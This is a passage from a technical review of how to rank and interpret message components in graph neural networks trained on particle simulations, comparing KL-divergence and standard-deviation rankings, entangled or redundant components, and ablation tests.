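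Comparing the two ranking rules on KL networks requires no extra training. A researcher can run the edge model once, then rank the components by the standard deviation of their means and again by their average KL divergence. Suppose the top two components by KL divergence on 2D springs had an R² of 0.88. If the top two by standard deviation had the same R², the choice of rule wouldn't explain the gap between the KL and L1 networks. If they had an R² of 0.99, most of the gap would come from the rule.

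KL ranking is harder to apply to unpenalized and L1 networks, because their components have a single value on each edge instead of a distribution. One option is to freeze the trained network, rescale every component to mean 0 and variance 1, and adjust the node model so that its predictions stay the same. The researcher would then add noise to each component and train only the noise levels, with the prediction error plus the KL penalty as the loss. Components that the node model relies on should end up with little noise and a high KL divergence. The resulting ranking is a close but not exact equivalent of the one the two studies used.

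The comparison also needs an upper bound on how well any ranking could do. Since the true forces are known, a researcher can fit each of the 100 components to them and find the two or three that match best. If even those have a low R², no ranking could have found a good match among the individual components. If they have a high R² but the ranking didn't select them, the problem is the ranking rule. This check would show which explanation is right for the L1 network on charges.

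Researchers should train each kind of network with several penalty strengths and random starts, so that they can compare L1 and KL networks that predict about equally well and see how much the results vary by chance. According to the SymTorch tutorial, a shortened training run takes about 30 minutes on a cloud GPU. Five training settings with five random starts each would take about 12.5 hours per force law, not counting the formula searches.

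## Near-constant components

Both rules average over inputs, so either can misjudge a component whose value hardly changes between inputs. Such a component may be useless, or it may matter in a way that the averages don't show. Comparing the two rules on the same network would not remove this shared weakness.

The table shows four components of a network with noisy messages. For comparison, a useful component whose mean has a standard deviation of about 1, with noise of 0.1, has a KL divergence of 2.30 nats, all of which is information.

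| Component | Mean on each edge | Noise σ | Standard deviation of the mean | KL (nats) | Information about the edge (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idle offset | always 3 | 1 | 0 | 4.50 | 0 |
| Neighbour counter | always 3 | 1 | 0 | 4.50 | 0 |
| Rare switch | 1 on 0.1% of edges, otherwise 0 | 0.1 | 0.032 | 1.81 | at most 0.008 |
| Small, precise signal | spread evenly from −0.05 to 0.05 | 0.001 | 0.029 | 6.41 | about 3.2 |

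Standard-deviation ranking puts all four below the useful component, while KL ranking puts three of them above it.

### The idle offset

When each particle has three neighbours, an idle offset gives the node model a sum that averages 9 at every particle, so the sum carries no information about any of them. Standard-deviation ranking correctly puts this component last. KL ranking puts it too high, because its KL divergence of 4.5 nats comes entirely from mismatch with the prior. Aka and colleagues point out that a latent feature can transmit information only if its KL divergence is above 0. The idle offset meets this condition but transmits no information, and their threshold of 0.1 nats would count it as active.

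A network that has converged under the KL penalty shouldn't contain a near-constant component whose mean is offset from 0, because training can remove the offset without changing the predictions. The last layer of the edge model adds a constant to each component, so if the mean is 3, lowering that constant by 3 brings it to 0. If the node model gives the component any weight, it can adjust its own constants to compensate. The predictions stay the same and the loss falls by 4.5β.

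Removing the offset takes time, however. Suppose training uses plain gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.001 and changes only that one constant. The mean then takes about 3,400 steps to shrink from 3 to 0.1 if β is 1, and about 3.4 million if β is 0.001. Adam, the optimizer that Cranmer and colleagues use, rescales its steps, so the number of steps should depend less on β. Starting with a β of 0 and raising it gradually also lets offsets build up before anything penalizes them.

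Rolínek, Zietlow and Martius (2018), in *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)*, measured how soon unused features come to add almost nothing to the KL penalty. They compared the full penalty with a simplified version that omits every feature whose mean has a standard deviation below 0.5. An idle offset would make the two differ. The difference stayed below 3% for at least the last 90.6% of training in every case, and usually for more than the last 97%. This suggests that idle offsets disappear early, at least in autoencoders with a suitable β.

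A ranking from early in training can also pick components that later become inactive. Clapham, Bonheme and Grzes (2026), in *Unifying Latent Collapse Metrics*, found latent features whose means began to vary as training started and then became almost constant. They interpret these as features that were useful at first but became redundant, so the penalty removed them.

Clapham and colleagues also note that the KL divergence can stay large because of its noise terms even when the mean hardly varies. If a network's design fixes the noise at 0.1, every component scores at least 1.81 nats however long training lasts. The noise adds the same amount to every score, so the ranking doesn't change, but every component would count as active under a threshold of 0.1 nats.

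### The neighbour counter

If a component equals c on every edge, its sum at a node is c times the number of neighbours, so it can count neighbours. Such a component can have exactly the same mean and noise as an uninformative constant offset. In the particle simulations, all particles in a system have the same number of neighbours, so the sum is the same for every particle and the component is only an offset.

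This is why Cranmer and colleagues expect the formula for a message to include an arbitrary constant. Their formula for the discontinuous force in two dimensions includes the constant −0.038, which adds −0.114 to the sum over three neighbours. A node model trained on four particles can learn to cancel this offset. With eight particles, the constants would add up to −0.266, so the same correction would be wrong. The argument that messages must be linear transformations of the forces rules out such constants only on the assumption that predictions are perfect for any number of particles.

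The number of neighbours varies among dark matter halos because edges join only halos that are close together. The paper gives an average of 71 neighbours, but its totals of 215,854 halos and 30,437,218 directed edges work out to 141 incoming edges per halo. The node model has no other source for a halo's neighbour count, which should help it predict how dense the halo's surroundings are.

Suppose the number of neighbours has a standard deviation of 50, and the counter has a mean of 3 and noise with a standard deviation of 1. At a typical halo, the noise in the sum has a standard deviation of about 12, while differences in the number of neighbours shift the sum by about 150. The sum can carry around 2.5 nats of information about the number of neighbours, although no single message carries information about its edge.

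Standard-deviation ranking over edges misses the counter completely. KL ranking scores it at 4.5 nats, but gives an idle offset the same score. The two are easier to tell apart in a converged network, because training should remove an idle offset and bring the average of μ² + σ² to 1 for a component in use. In such a network, a component with a constant mean of 0.995 and noise of 0.1 would score 2.30 nats and would probably be a counter.

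(Even components that match the prior exactly can reveal the number of neighbours. The sum of N independent draws from the prior has a variance of N, so a node model that received 98 such sums could in principle estimate N to within about 14%.)

The halo network's top component seems to partly count nearby halos, because its formula includes a constant, C₄, fitted at 0.438, that adds a fixed contribution from each one. Standard-deviation ranking found this component because its value also depends on mass and distance.

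The other 99 components could still include a separate counter. Ranking by standard deviation would miss it, because a constant has a standard deviation of 0 whatever its size. The L1 penalty wouldn't necessarily remove it, since a constant of 0.01 adds only 0.0001 to the loss but sums to 1.41 over 141 neighbours.

In the run without the densest halos, the network's error on its training data was 0.0634 and the formula's was 0.0811. A missing counter could explain part of this gap, although a short formula would probably lose some accuracy anyway. The averages of the 99 components would show whether any of them could be a counter, but the paper reports only their standard deviations.

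### The rare switch

In the two-dimensional simulations, about 0.1% of pairs start less than 0.063 apart. Under the 1/r² law, two such particles of mass 1 attract each other with a force above 180, compared with about 0.36 at the median distance. A component that equals 1 for these pairs and 0 for all others could therefore determine the prediction for them.

Its standard deviation is only √(0.001 × 0.999), or 0.032. The information it carries is at most

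−0.001 ln 0.001 − 0.999 ln 0.999 ≈ 0.008 nats,

because someone who always guessed 0 would almost always be right. Both numbers are low because the switch fires rarely, and they don't depend on what happens when it does. For the discontinuous force, which starts at a distance of 2, about 37% of pairs start far enough apart to feel it. A switch for that force would have a standard deviation of 0.48 and carry up to 0.66 nats.

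The KL divergence of a rare switch depends on how the network encodes it. With noise of 0.1 on every edge, the switch scores 1.81 nats, only 0.0005 nats more than a component that is always 0 with the same noise. The network can reduce this penalty by sending pure noise on ordinary edges and a mean of 4.4 with noise of 0.1 when the switch fires. The node model can then treat any value above 4 as a signal, because pure noise exceeds 4 only about once in 32,000 draws. The KL divergence is then 11.5 nats on edges where the switch fires and zero on all others. The average is 0.0115 nats, which places the component near the bottom of the ranking.

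The KL penalty may even prevent the network from learning the switch. If each particle has one neighbour and β is 1, the switch lowers the total loss only if it reduces the prediction error by more than 11.5 each time it fires. The L1 penalty for a value of 1 is only 0.01, so a much smaller improvement is enough. A network trained with the L1 penalty could therefore learn a switch that one trained with the KL penalty would not, but standard-deviation ranking would still rank that switch low.

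Ranking by entropy, a measure of how unpredictable a value is, doesn't solve this problem, because it would put components that are rarely far from 0 even lower than ranking by variance does. Clapham and colleagues constructed a variable that is usually close to 0 but sometimes takes large values, and adjusted the large values to keep the variance fixed. With a variance of 1, for example, a variable that departs from 0 on 1% of inputs typically takes values of around 10 on those inputs. The entropy was lower when the large values were rarer. Entropy can therefore distinguish such a component from one that has the same variance but varies on all inputs, which a variance threshold can't do.

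### A small but precise signal

The small signal in the table has a slightly lower standard deviation than the rare switch, but it carries about 400 times as much information because its noise is low. Clapham and colleagues give upper and lower limits on this information for components whose noise is the same on every input. The upper limit is the formula for normally distributed means, ½ ln(1 + v/σ²), where v is the variance of the mean. The lower limit replaces v with the variance of a normal distribution that has the same entropy as the mean. For the small signal, the limits are 3.36 and 3.19 nats.

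Ranking by standard deviation puts the small signal far too low, and the active-unit threshold of 0.01 would classify it as inactive. Ranking by KL divergence puts it first, with 6.41 nats. Much of this score comes from mismatch with the prior, as with component B in the earlier comparison.

The high rank is also partly luck. A component whose mean is always 0, with the same noise, would also score 6.41 nats, because the variation in the mean adds only 0.0004 nats. Nearly all of the score comes from the low noise, which is good evidence of a useful signal only if training would have raised the noise in a component without one. If training fully converged, the small signal would grow until its total variance was 1 and would score 3.36 nats, while the constant component would return to the prior and score 0.

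### Active, passive and mixed variables

Rolínek and colleagues call a latent feature of a variational autoencoder passive if its mean stays close to 0, its noise variance stays close to 1, and the decoder (the half of the network that reconstructs the input) does not use it. They call a feature active if its noise variance is much smaller than 1.

Bonheme and Grzes (2021), in *Be More Active!*, extended these definitions from single inputs to whole datasets. A feature can be active on every input, passive on every input, or active on some and passive on others. They call the last kind mixed.

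Passive features are easy to misread because their means and sampled values look very different. The mean of a passive feature is almost constant, but the network adds noise with a variance of about 1 each time it samples a value. In an autoencoder that Bonheme and Grzes trained on images of simple shapes, the means of one passive feature stayed roughly between −0.02 and 0.03 over 10,000 images, while its sampled values ranged from about −4 to 4. The means and samples of an active feature had almost the same distribution.

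In the flow network that Schwarz and colleagues trained with β at 0.0001, latent feature 7 had the third-largest standard deviation, but changing it hardly affected the output. Noise in the samples may explain its high rank.

The means of a mixed feature have a sharp peak at 0, from the inputs on which the feature is passive, and a broader spread, from the inputs on which it is active. Some networks need such features. For example, *Disentanglement by means of action-induced representations* (2026) describes a model in which different actions require different latent features. The penalty fills a feature with noise for the actions that don't require it, so the feature is active for some actions and passive for others.

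Bonheme and Grzes classify features by their noise variance. A feature is passive if this variance averages between 0.9 and 1.1 over the inputs and hardly changes from one input to another, and active if it averages below 0.1 and hardly changes. They call every other feature mixed, even one that has a noise variance of 0.2 on every input and so doesn't switch between two states.

The rule also misses rare switches. A switch that sends pure noise on 99.9% of edges is a mixed feature by definition, but its noise variance averages 0.999, so the rule classifies it as passive. The same happens to any feature that is active on fewer than about 10% of inputs and sends pure noise on the rest. The rule would also classify the idle offset and the neighbour counter in the table as passive, because their noise variance is 1 on every edge. This is correct for the offset but wrong for the counter, which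 the node model uses.

### What passive means still contain

The tiny variations in a passive feature's mean can still reflect properties of the images. Bonheme and Grzes trained simple classifiers to predict these properties from different groups of features. Classifiers given the sampled values of passive features did no better than chance, but those given the means beat chance by a margin that grew as β increased.

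Clapham and colleagues found the same kind of leftover information after correcting for the small scale of passive means. It was strongest in autoencoders whose prior depends on the image's label, where they could read the label from nearly every passive feature. The average correlation between passive means and other features was 0.17 to 0.23, compared with 0.03 to 0.04 among active means.

The decoder can hardly use this information during training, because it receives the samples instead of the means. If a passive mean has a standard deviation of 0.01 and the noise has a standard deviation of 1, each sample carries at most 0.00005 nats. But a researcher who rescales every mean to a variance of 1 removes the main sign that a feature is passive. Symbolic regression on a passive message component could then return a formula that looks like a force, even though the node model ignores the component.

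### Simple checks

Reporting each component's average mean separately reveals an idle offset. The KL score includes half the square of this average, and subtracting that term lowers the idle offset's score from 4.5 nats to 0 without changing the score of a component centred on 0. A constant component with very little noise would still score high, so the report should also include the standard deviation of each component's mean.

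Subtracting the average also hides a neighbour counter, so the summed messages need their own ranking. A researcher can add up each component's means at every node and take the standard deviation over nodes. In a graph where every particle has three neighbours, a constant component still gets 0. In the halo graph, a constant of 0.01 would get 0.5 if the number of neighbours had a standard deviation of 50. For comparison, 141 independent values with a standard deviation of 0.01 and an average of 0 have a sum with a standard deviation of only about 0.12. (Replacing the counter with its average on each edge wouldn't reveal it, because it already equals its average.)

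A rare switch can be identified by its extreme values. Its largest value is more than 30 standard deviations from its median, and the inputs that produce this value show what it responds to. In a network with noisy messages, the largest KL divergence on any single edge also helps identify the switch. For the switch that sends pure noise on ordinary edges, this maximum is 11.5 nats, while the average is 0.0115 nats.

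The sample has to be large enough to include some of these inputs. If a component fires on one edge in 1,000, a sample of 1,000 independent edges has a 37% chance of containing no firings. The 5,000 random examples that Cranmer and colleagues use for a formula search would contain about five. A researcher who finds a switch should therefore collect more examples of the inputs that trigger it before searching for its formula.

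## Entangled components

Both rules score components one at a time, so they work best when each component carries one quantity and no other component repeats it. Force messages often don't meet these conditions, and the main argument for expecting forces in the messages implies that they will appear as mixtures.

### Why messages mix forces

As described earlier, Cranmer and colleagues argue that a node model with perfect predictions has to treat messages additively. In symbols, let e₁, e₂ and so on be the messages from a particle's neighbours, and let φ(v, e) be the node model's output for a receiving particle with features v and a summed message e. Ignoring mass, perfect predictions for any number of neighbours require

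φ(v, e₁ + e₂ + …) = φ(v, e₁) + φ(v, e₂) + …

A continuous function with this property is linear, so the node model multiplies the summed message by a matrix A for a given receiving particle. If messages have as many components as forces, A has an inverse, and each message is A⁻¹ times the force.

In two dimensions, each component is therefore a multiple of the horizontal force f_x plus a multiple of the vertical force f_y, and the argument doesn't require either multiple to be zero. Cranmer and colleagues call the expected messages rotations of the true forces in their main text, but their appendix only establishes that they are linear transformations, which can also stretch and shear. For example, the components could be f_x and f_x + 0.1f_y. These have a correlation of 0.995, and the vertical force can be recovered only from their difference.

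The argument has at least two weak points. The matrix A can depend on the receiving particle, for example on its mass, so different particles can receive different mixtures. Training on a fixed number of neighbours also allows the added constants discussed earlier.

Real predictions aren't perfect either, and the argument puts no limit on how far the messages can then depart from a linear transformation. In the 2020 study, the messages of the right-sized networks were still close to a linear transformation. The fit was poorest for charges in two dimensions, where the predictions were also worst.

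Spare components are the most serious problem. Suppose component 1 is f_x + 10h and component 2 is h, where h is any unrelated quantity with the same variance as f_x. The node model can recover f_x exactly by subtracting 10 times component 2 from component 1. Component 1 has the largest spread, but f_x accounts for only about 1% of its variance. This kind of cancellation could explain why the unpenalized spring network predicted well even though its top components didn't look like forces, but neither force-law study tested this. The L1 and KL penalties both discourage such cancellation.

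Ranking only orders the components a network has already learned, so it can't separate any that are mixtures. How much this matters depends on the force law. A mixture of spring forces, for example, still has a short formula, like the one recovered from the L1 network.

Other laws become much harder to read. Tan and colleagues used a random linear map to turn the three variables of the Lorenz system, a standard example of chaos, into ten measurements. They then trained a network to compress the ten numbers back to three and predict how those three change. The number of hidden coordinates was correct, so there was nothing to rank. The true equations have seven terms in total, but one of the three recovered formulas is

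(−0.14x₂ + 11.59)(x₂ − x₀) + (0.82x₁ + 4.16)(0.50x₂ + 0.61x₀ + x₁ + 7.09) − 34.48.

After a linear change of coordinates, the three formulas together reproduce the system's two-lobed shape. Tan and colleagues attribute the formulas' difference from the true equations to the arbitrary coordinates and to errors in what the network learned.

### Rotation

No direction is special in the particle simulations, so f_x and f_y have the same variance and are uncorrelated. The component cos θ · f_x + sin θ · f_y has that same variance at every angle θ, because cos²θ + sin²θ = 1. If a network sends two such components at right angles, their ranking depends on their scales and on chance differences in the sample, so a higher rank doesn't mean that a component matters more.

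The joint distribution of the two components is the same after any rotation, so no statistic computed from their values alone can determine the angle.

When the variances differ, rotation can hide a real order. If f_x had a variance of 4 and f_y a variance of 1, a 45° rotation would give two components with a variance of 2.5 each. The components would tie, even though f_x has twice the standard deviation of f_y.

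Rolínek and colleagues give the example of a network that describes faces by their angle, skin brightness and hair length. Rotating these three numbers into mixtures of one another allows equally good reconstructions, but each number loses its separate meaning. Rotation obscures less when the components represent forces, because the horizontal and vertical axes are themselves an arbitrary choice. A researcher who keeps both components and reads both formulas still gets the whole force law.

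The argument for linear messages also suggests a way to undo the rotation. Given a single message, an ideal node model returns the force from that neighbour in ordinary horizontal and vertical coordinates. A node model trained only on sums of three messages may be inaccurate on a single one, so it would be safer to replace one of the three and record how the prediction changes. This gives the difference between two forces (or accelerations) regardless of how the message components mix the horizontal and vertical directions, but it doesn't explain any individual component.

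### Redundancy

Suppose a network sends three components, f_y, 0.9f_y and 0.5f_x, where the vertical force f_y and the horizontal force f_x each have a standard deviation of 1. The components then have standard deviations of 1, 0.9 and 0.5. Someone who keeps the top two gets the vertical force twice and misses the horizontal force.

Tan and colleagues may have had this problem with their unpenalized spring network, where the formulas for both selected components contained only the vertical displacement. The network also predicted horizontal accelerations, so the horizontal force must have been in the other 98 components or in a part of the top two that the formulas left out. For example, if the second component were f_y + 0.1f_x, the search might have dropped the small horizontal term to keep the formula short.

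The L1 penalty does little to prevent duplicates. One component of size 1 incurs the same penalty as two copies of size 0.5, and the node model can add the copies together using the same weights. Only the very weak penalty on the weights favours the single component. The L1 penalty also doesn't favour any angle for the spring force, because the average absolute size of a mixture is the same in every direction.

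### Adding up KL scores

The KL score has a similar problem with duplicates, and here it is possible to calculate how much the scores count twice. Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in VAEs*, split the KL divergence of a whole set of hidden numbers into three parts:

summed KL = joint information + total correlation + mismatch with the prior.

The joint information is what all the components together carry about the input. The mismatch is the sum of each component's mismatch with the prior, as in the formula for one component. Total correlation, which *Disentangling by Factorising* (2018) credits to Watanabe (1960), measures how much the components depend on each other. It is the KL divergence of their joint distribution from the product of their individual distributions, and it is zero only when the components are independent.

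Each component's own score is its information plus its mismatch. Adding up these scores and comparing the result with the formula above shows that

sum of the separate informations = joint information + total correlation.

Total correlation is therefore exactly the amount counted more than once.

Suppose two components carry the same normally distributed signal, each with its own independent noise and a signal-to-noise ratio of 100. Both have a total variance of 1, so there is no mismatch with the prior. Each scores ½ ln 101 = 2.31 nats, for a sum of 4.62 nats. Averaging them halves the noise variance, which is equivalent to one component with a ratio of 200. Together they therefore carry only ½ ln 201 = 2.65 nats, and the other 1.96 nats are total correlation.

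If we add a third component that carries the other part of the force with a signal-to-noise ratio of 10, it scores ½ ln 11 = 1.20 nats, so KL ranking puts it last and keeps the two copies. The copies carry 2.65 nats together, while the first copy and the third component would carry 3.51 nats.

Training under the KL penalty should discourage such copies, because a single component with a ratio of 200 would give the node model the same information with a KL divergence of 2.65 nats instead of 4.62. Copies are therefore mainly a concern in KL networks that haven't converged or have a very small β.

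Total correlation takes some work to measure in a trained network because it depends on the overall distribution of the messages, which depends on every edge in the data. Chen and colleagues point out that a simple estimate from a small batch tends to be too low, and their own weighted estimate is also biased. *Disentangling by Factorising* instead estimates total correlation by training a classifier to tell real sets of hidden numbers from sets in which each number has been shuffled independently across inputs.

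An approximation that takes less computation treats the components as jointly normal and computes −½ times the logarithm of the determinant of their correlation matrix. The two copies have a correlation of 0.99, so the approximation gives the correct 1.96 nats. It would miss a nonlinear dependence, such as one component being the square of another.

Total correlation is the same at every angle, so it also can't detect a rotation of the spring force. The mutual information gap of Chen and colleagues can detect both rotated and duplicated components, but it requires the true quantities, so it can't be used when the law is unknown. For each quantity, the gap is the information in the most informative component minus the information in the second most informative one, divided by the quantity's entropy. These values are then averaged over the quantities. The gap for f_y is about 0 both for two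 copies of f_y and for two components at 45° to the axes, so it doesn't distinguish these cases. Because forces are continuous, the definition also needs some adjustment, as Rolínek and colleagues made for their experiments.

### Joint coding

Two components can also matter only in combination. Suppose a and b are independent bits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the correct output is their exclusive-or, which is 1 only when they differ. Someone who knows either bit alone can only guess the output, but someone who knows both can always get it right.

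| | Information about the input (nats) | Information about the output (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| a alone | 0.69 | 0 |
| b alone | 0.69 | 0 |
| a and b together | 1.39 | 0.69 |

Standard-deviation ranking and KL ranking don't use the output, so neither would rank a or b low for this reason. The danger is in keeping only one of the two bits, or in checking each component separately against the output. Jolliffe's advice to test each principal component against the outcome works for linear regression, but testing a and b one at a time would lead to rejecting both.

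Summing messages prevents this kind of coding between two message components. The messages (0, 1) and (1, 0) from two neighbours sum to (1, 1), and so do (0, 0) and (1, 1). The exclusive-ors of each message's components add up to 2 in the first case and 0 in the second, so a node model that receives only the sum can't compute both totals correctly. The edge model has to compute the exclusive-or before the messages are added.

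A message could still be jointly coded with the receiving particle's own features. Electric charge is a natural example, because neither charge alone determines the sign of the force. The edge model could leave out the receiving particle's charge, q₁, and send components such as q₂Δx/r³, where q₂ is the sending particle's charge, and the node model could then multiply by q₁. Predictions could be excellent, but a linear fit between these messages and the true forces would have an R² of 0, because q₁ is −1 as often as it is 1.

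This might be why the top components of Cranmer and colleagues' L1 networks had almost no linear relationship to the charge force. The main evidence against it is that symbolic regression also failed on these networks, even though q₂Δx/r³ is a short formula. Fitting the messages separately for positively and negatively charged receiving particles would settle the question. If the node model supplies the sign, both fits should be good and their coefficients should have opposite signs.

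### Choosing a subspace

One remedy is to look for important directions in the space of whole messages instead of single components. Principal component analysis does this by variance. For the components f_y, 0.9f_y and 0.5f_x, it finds one direction with a variance of 1.81 that carries the vertical force, one with a variance of 0.25 that carries the horizontal force, and one with no variance. The top two directions therefore capture the whole force, unlike the top two components.

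Li, Tolias and Pitkow (2022), in *Learning Dynamics and Structure of Complex Systems Using Graph Neural Networks*, analysed graph-network messages as vectors to avoid losing information when a quantity spans several components. They present this as an advantage over the approach of Cranmer and colleagues. Their networks, trained on 36 systems of connected variables at once, imitated belief propagation, an algorithm in which the variables repeatedly exchange messages to estimate the probable value of each.

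The messages had 12 components but an effective dimension of only about 3.37. If λ is the variance along each principal component, the effective dimension is

(sum of λ)² / (sum of λ²).

This equals the number of directions when they all have the same variance and is smaller when a few dominate, so it isn't a count of the directions a model needs. In the three-component example it is only 1.27, although the prediction requires two directions.

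It can also be too high. Li and colleagues tried as few as 2 message components and found that the number had no significant effect on how well the networks fitted the data. The messages on each edge followed a curved line, and these lines differed in position and orientation. A single varying quantity can therefore take up several linear directions.

A subspace chosen by variance can also leave out information the model uses. In the earlier cancellation example, where the components are f_x + 10h and h, the first principal component is almost entirely h. The force lies almost exactly along the second principal component, which a researcher would probably discard because it has only 0.01% of the variance.

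Tan and colleagues found that restricting layers to a variance-based subspace can make a model's predictions worse. They compressed layers of a small language model to 32 principal components at the input and 8 at the output, then replaced the layers with formulas. At most settings, the compression alone worsened the model's predictions about as much as the compression and formulas together. They conclude that the compression, not the formulas, was the limiting factor.

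A subspace based on the node model would avoid the cancellation problem. A researcher could compute, for many inputs, how each component of the predicted acceleration changes with each component of the summed message. If the node model is linear in the messages, as the argument requires, the 2 × 100 table of these slopes identifies the two directions the model uses for a given particle. This takes little computation, but the slopes may differ between particles, and a nonlinear node model may use more than two directions overall.

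Neither kind of subspace determines the axes inside it. *PCA-VAE* (2026) describes an autoencoder that uses principal components to order its latent features, which ordinary variational autoencoders leave unordered. In a test on a face image, each of the first five components controlled one coherent change. But variance can only order components whose variances differ. The two parts of a spring force have equal variances, so principal component analysis would return arbitrary axes for them.

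### Choosing components one at a time

Keeping the original components can be more convenient, because each one is an actual output of the edge model. To avoid duplicates, a researcher can choose them one at a time, based on how much each adds to those already chosen. If the components are f_y, 0.9f_y and 0.5f_x, the researcher chooses f_y first. A linear fit to f_y explains all the variation in 0.9f_y and none in 0.5f_x, so the researcher chooses 0.5f_x next.

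The same method works with information. Once the first of the two noisy copies has been ranked, the second adds only 0.34 nats. The component that carries the other part of the force adds its full 1.20 nats, so it ranks second even though its individual score is the lowest of the three.

Both versions measure what a component adds to the description of the messages, so they could still select a component that the node model does not use. Choosing the component that most improves the prediction solves this but takes more computation. For every candidate, the researcher has to train a node model that receives only that candidate and the components already chosen. Picking two components out of 100 takes 199 such trainings.

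This version also fails when components only improve the prediction together. Neither bit of an exclusive-or helps by itself, so a search that stops when no single component helps would never select either. Continuous components can cause nearly the same problem when one cancels part of another. The component f_x + 10h alone explains 1% of the variance of f_x and h alone explains none, but together they explain all of it. Trying every pair would find both cases, but would take 4,950 trainings for 100 components, and trying every group of three would take 161,700.

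In their language-model experiment, Tan and colleagues replaced each of the 28 layers separately, ranked the layers by how much each replacement hurt the predictions, and then combined replacements in that order. They note that the gains from replacing several layers don't add up, because they had fitted each replacement in isolation. Re-ranking the remaining layers after every replacement would account for this but require many more evaluations.

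### Independent noise and aligned axes

The other remedy acts during training. KL networks add noise to each component independently, and Rolínek and colleagues showed that in variational autoencoders such noise can favour particular axes. With independent noise, rotating the hidden numbers and reversing the rotation in the decoder can change the loss, which would stay the same if the noise could have any covariance.

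In one example, a decoder turns two hidden numbers, x and y, into three outputs: 4x + y, −3x + y and 5x − y. Noise in the hidden numbers adds 50σ_x² + 3σ_y² to the average squared error. Reducing the noise raises the KL penalty, so suppose the product σ_xσ_y is fixed at P. The added error is then smallest, at 24.5P, when x has much less noise than y.

After a 45° rotation, the two coefficients are 30.5 and 22.5, and the lowest possible error is 52.4P. Both hidden numbers now have a large effect, so the network needs high precision for both. The best axes are about 5° from the original ones. With those axes, the two hidden numbers change the outputs in perpendicular directions, and the error is 23.2P.

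This also explains why the KL penalty discourages copies. Rotating one used component and one idle component by 45° produces two copies of the same signal, and independent noise in the two components increases the KL penalty for that arrangement.

To test the effect, Rolínek and colleagues compared variational autoencoders that had independent noise with ones whose noise could have any covariance. They measured how far the decoder's axes were from perfect alignment (0 is best) and how well individual latent variables matched the known factors (1 is best).

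| Data | Misalignment, independent noise | Misalignment, any covariance | Match, independent noise | Match, any covariance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple shapes | 0.76 | 1.73 | 0.33 | 0.12 |
| Artificial data, linear | 0.00 | 0.34 | 0.99 | 0.71 |
| Artificial data, nonlinear | 0.18 | 0.55 | 0.73 | 0.42 |

Independent noise improved both measures on all three datasets. On the simple shapes, networks with unrestricted noise were hardly better aligned than a decoder with random weights, which had a misalignment of 1.86.

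According to *Disentanglement as Identifiable Pushforward Factorisation* (Allen, 2024), independent noise is optimal for a linear decoder only if the latent variables affect the output in perpendicular directions. This requirement fixes the latent axes except for their order and signs, whereas with unrestricted noise the axes can point in any direction. For nonlinear decoders, independent noise encourages perpendicular effects only on average over the noise, so the effects aren't guaranteed to be perpendicular at every point.

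The result requires the directions to have effects of different strengths. Allen treats equal strengths as an edge case that the theory can leave out, but they are the main case in the particle simulations. The horizontal and vertical forces affect the accelerations equally, so any rotation of them gives the same loss, and independent noise does not favour the ordinary axes.

Tan and colleagues found one displacement in each formula from their KL networks on springs and 1/r². This is weak evidence of an alignment effect, because a right-sized network without noise showed the same pattern on charges. The KL networks also predicted badly, and the formula search may have dropped small terms.

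A researcher could create a difference in strength on purpose by counting horizontal errors four times as much as vertical ones in a squared-error loss. This would make the loss four times as sensitive to the horizontal force. If the noise is small, a 45° mixture would then have a KL divergence about 0.22 nats per message higher than aligned components, so training would favor separating the two forces. However, vertical predictions would be less accurate, and training would recover only the axes that the researcher had chosen to weight.

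Aligned axes also don't have to match physical quantities. Rolínek and colleagues compare the alignment to principal component analysis because it favours directions by how much they change the output, and they add that it doesn't directly encourage independent factors. For example, the best match score of any network they tested on images of simple shapes was 0.33, far from 1. Kalinin (2026), in *The structure of variational autoencoder latent spaces and its consequences for representation*, also warns that alignment with the axes doesn't by itself separate physical factors.

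Independent noise doesn't make the components independent either, because, as *When Marginals Match but Structure Fails* (2026) points out, their means can still have any covariance. Kalinin shows that components can remain correlated even after full convergence. A KL network can therefore pass every check on its individual components and still send messages that repeat or mix the same forces.

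## Testing a ranking by removing components

A researcher can check whether a model uses a component by removing it and measuring how much the predictions change. If a ranking is right, removing the top components should change the predictions a lot, and removing the bottom ones should change them very little. Unlike the two ranking rules, this test involves the node model. The test's result depends on what replaces the removed component, whether components are removed one at a time or together, and whether the network is retrained afterwards.

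### What to put in a component's place

The node model needs 100 numbers, so removing a component means replacing it with a value that carries no information about the input. The usual replacements are zero, the component's average, and its value on another input chosen at random.

A constant component can look essential when it is replaced with zero but useless when it is replaced with its average. Suppose component 7 equals 3 on every edge, so its sum over three neighbours is always 9. The node model adds 0.2 times this sum to every horizontal acceleration and then subtracts 1.8 to cancel it. Replacing component 7 with its average changes nothing, but replacing it with zero shifts every horizontal acceleration by −1.8, far more than the unpenalized spring network's error of 0.047.

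The two tests answer different questions. The network does rely on receiving a 3, but the 3 reveals nothing about the particles, and a formula search would only return the constant. For deciding what to interpret, the average is the better choice. (It misses a neighbour counter unless the researcher replaces the sum at each particle instead of the value on each edge.)

To compare the replacements more generally, let m and v be the average and variance of the summed component that the node model receives, and let s be its sensitivity. If the predictions were accurate to begin with and the loss is roughly quadratic, removal raises the loss by the following amounts:

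| Replacement | Rise in loss | Constant component (m = 9, v = 0) | Force component (m = 0, v = 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | ½s(m² + v) | 40.5s | 1.5s |
| Average | ½sv | 0 | 1.5s |
| Another input's value | sv | 0 | 3s |

The last replacement has twice the effect of replacing a component with its average, because the mean squared difference between two independent draws is 2v. This doesn't change the order of the components.

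The average can also be a problem, because it may be a value the node model never normally receives. If a component copies the sending particle's charge, its sum over three neighbours is −3, −1, 1 or 3, but its average is 0, and the node model's output at 0 could be almost anything. Salfati (2026), in *Variance Is Not Importance*, reports a case in which the average did more damage than zero. Skipping one part of the last layer of the language model Mistral 7B raised perplexity by 3.05, while replacing that part's output with its average raised it by 4.51. Perplexity is roughly the number of words the model is choosing between, so lower is better.

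In a network trained with the KL penalty, a draw from the prior is a natural replacement for a removed component's value, because the node model already receives such noise from idle components. Setting an idle component to zero removes its noise and can slightly improve the predictions.

### When features are correlated

A value from another input is always realistic by itself, but it may not be realistic in combination with the remaining values. *The Physics Behind ML-based Quark-Gluon Taggers* (Vent, Winterhalder and Plehn, 2025) shows how this can distort importance scores. A quark-gluon tagger is a network that estimates whether a jet, a narrow spray of particles produced in a collider, came from a quark or a gluon.

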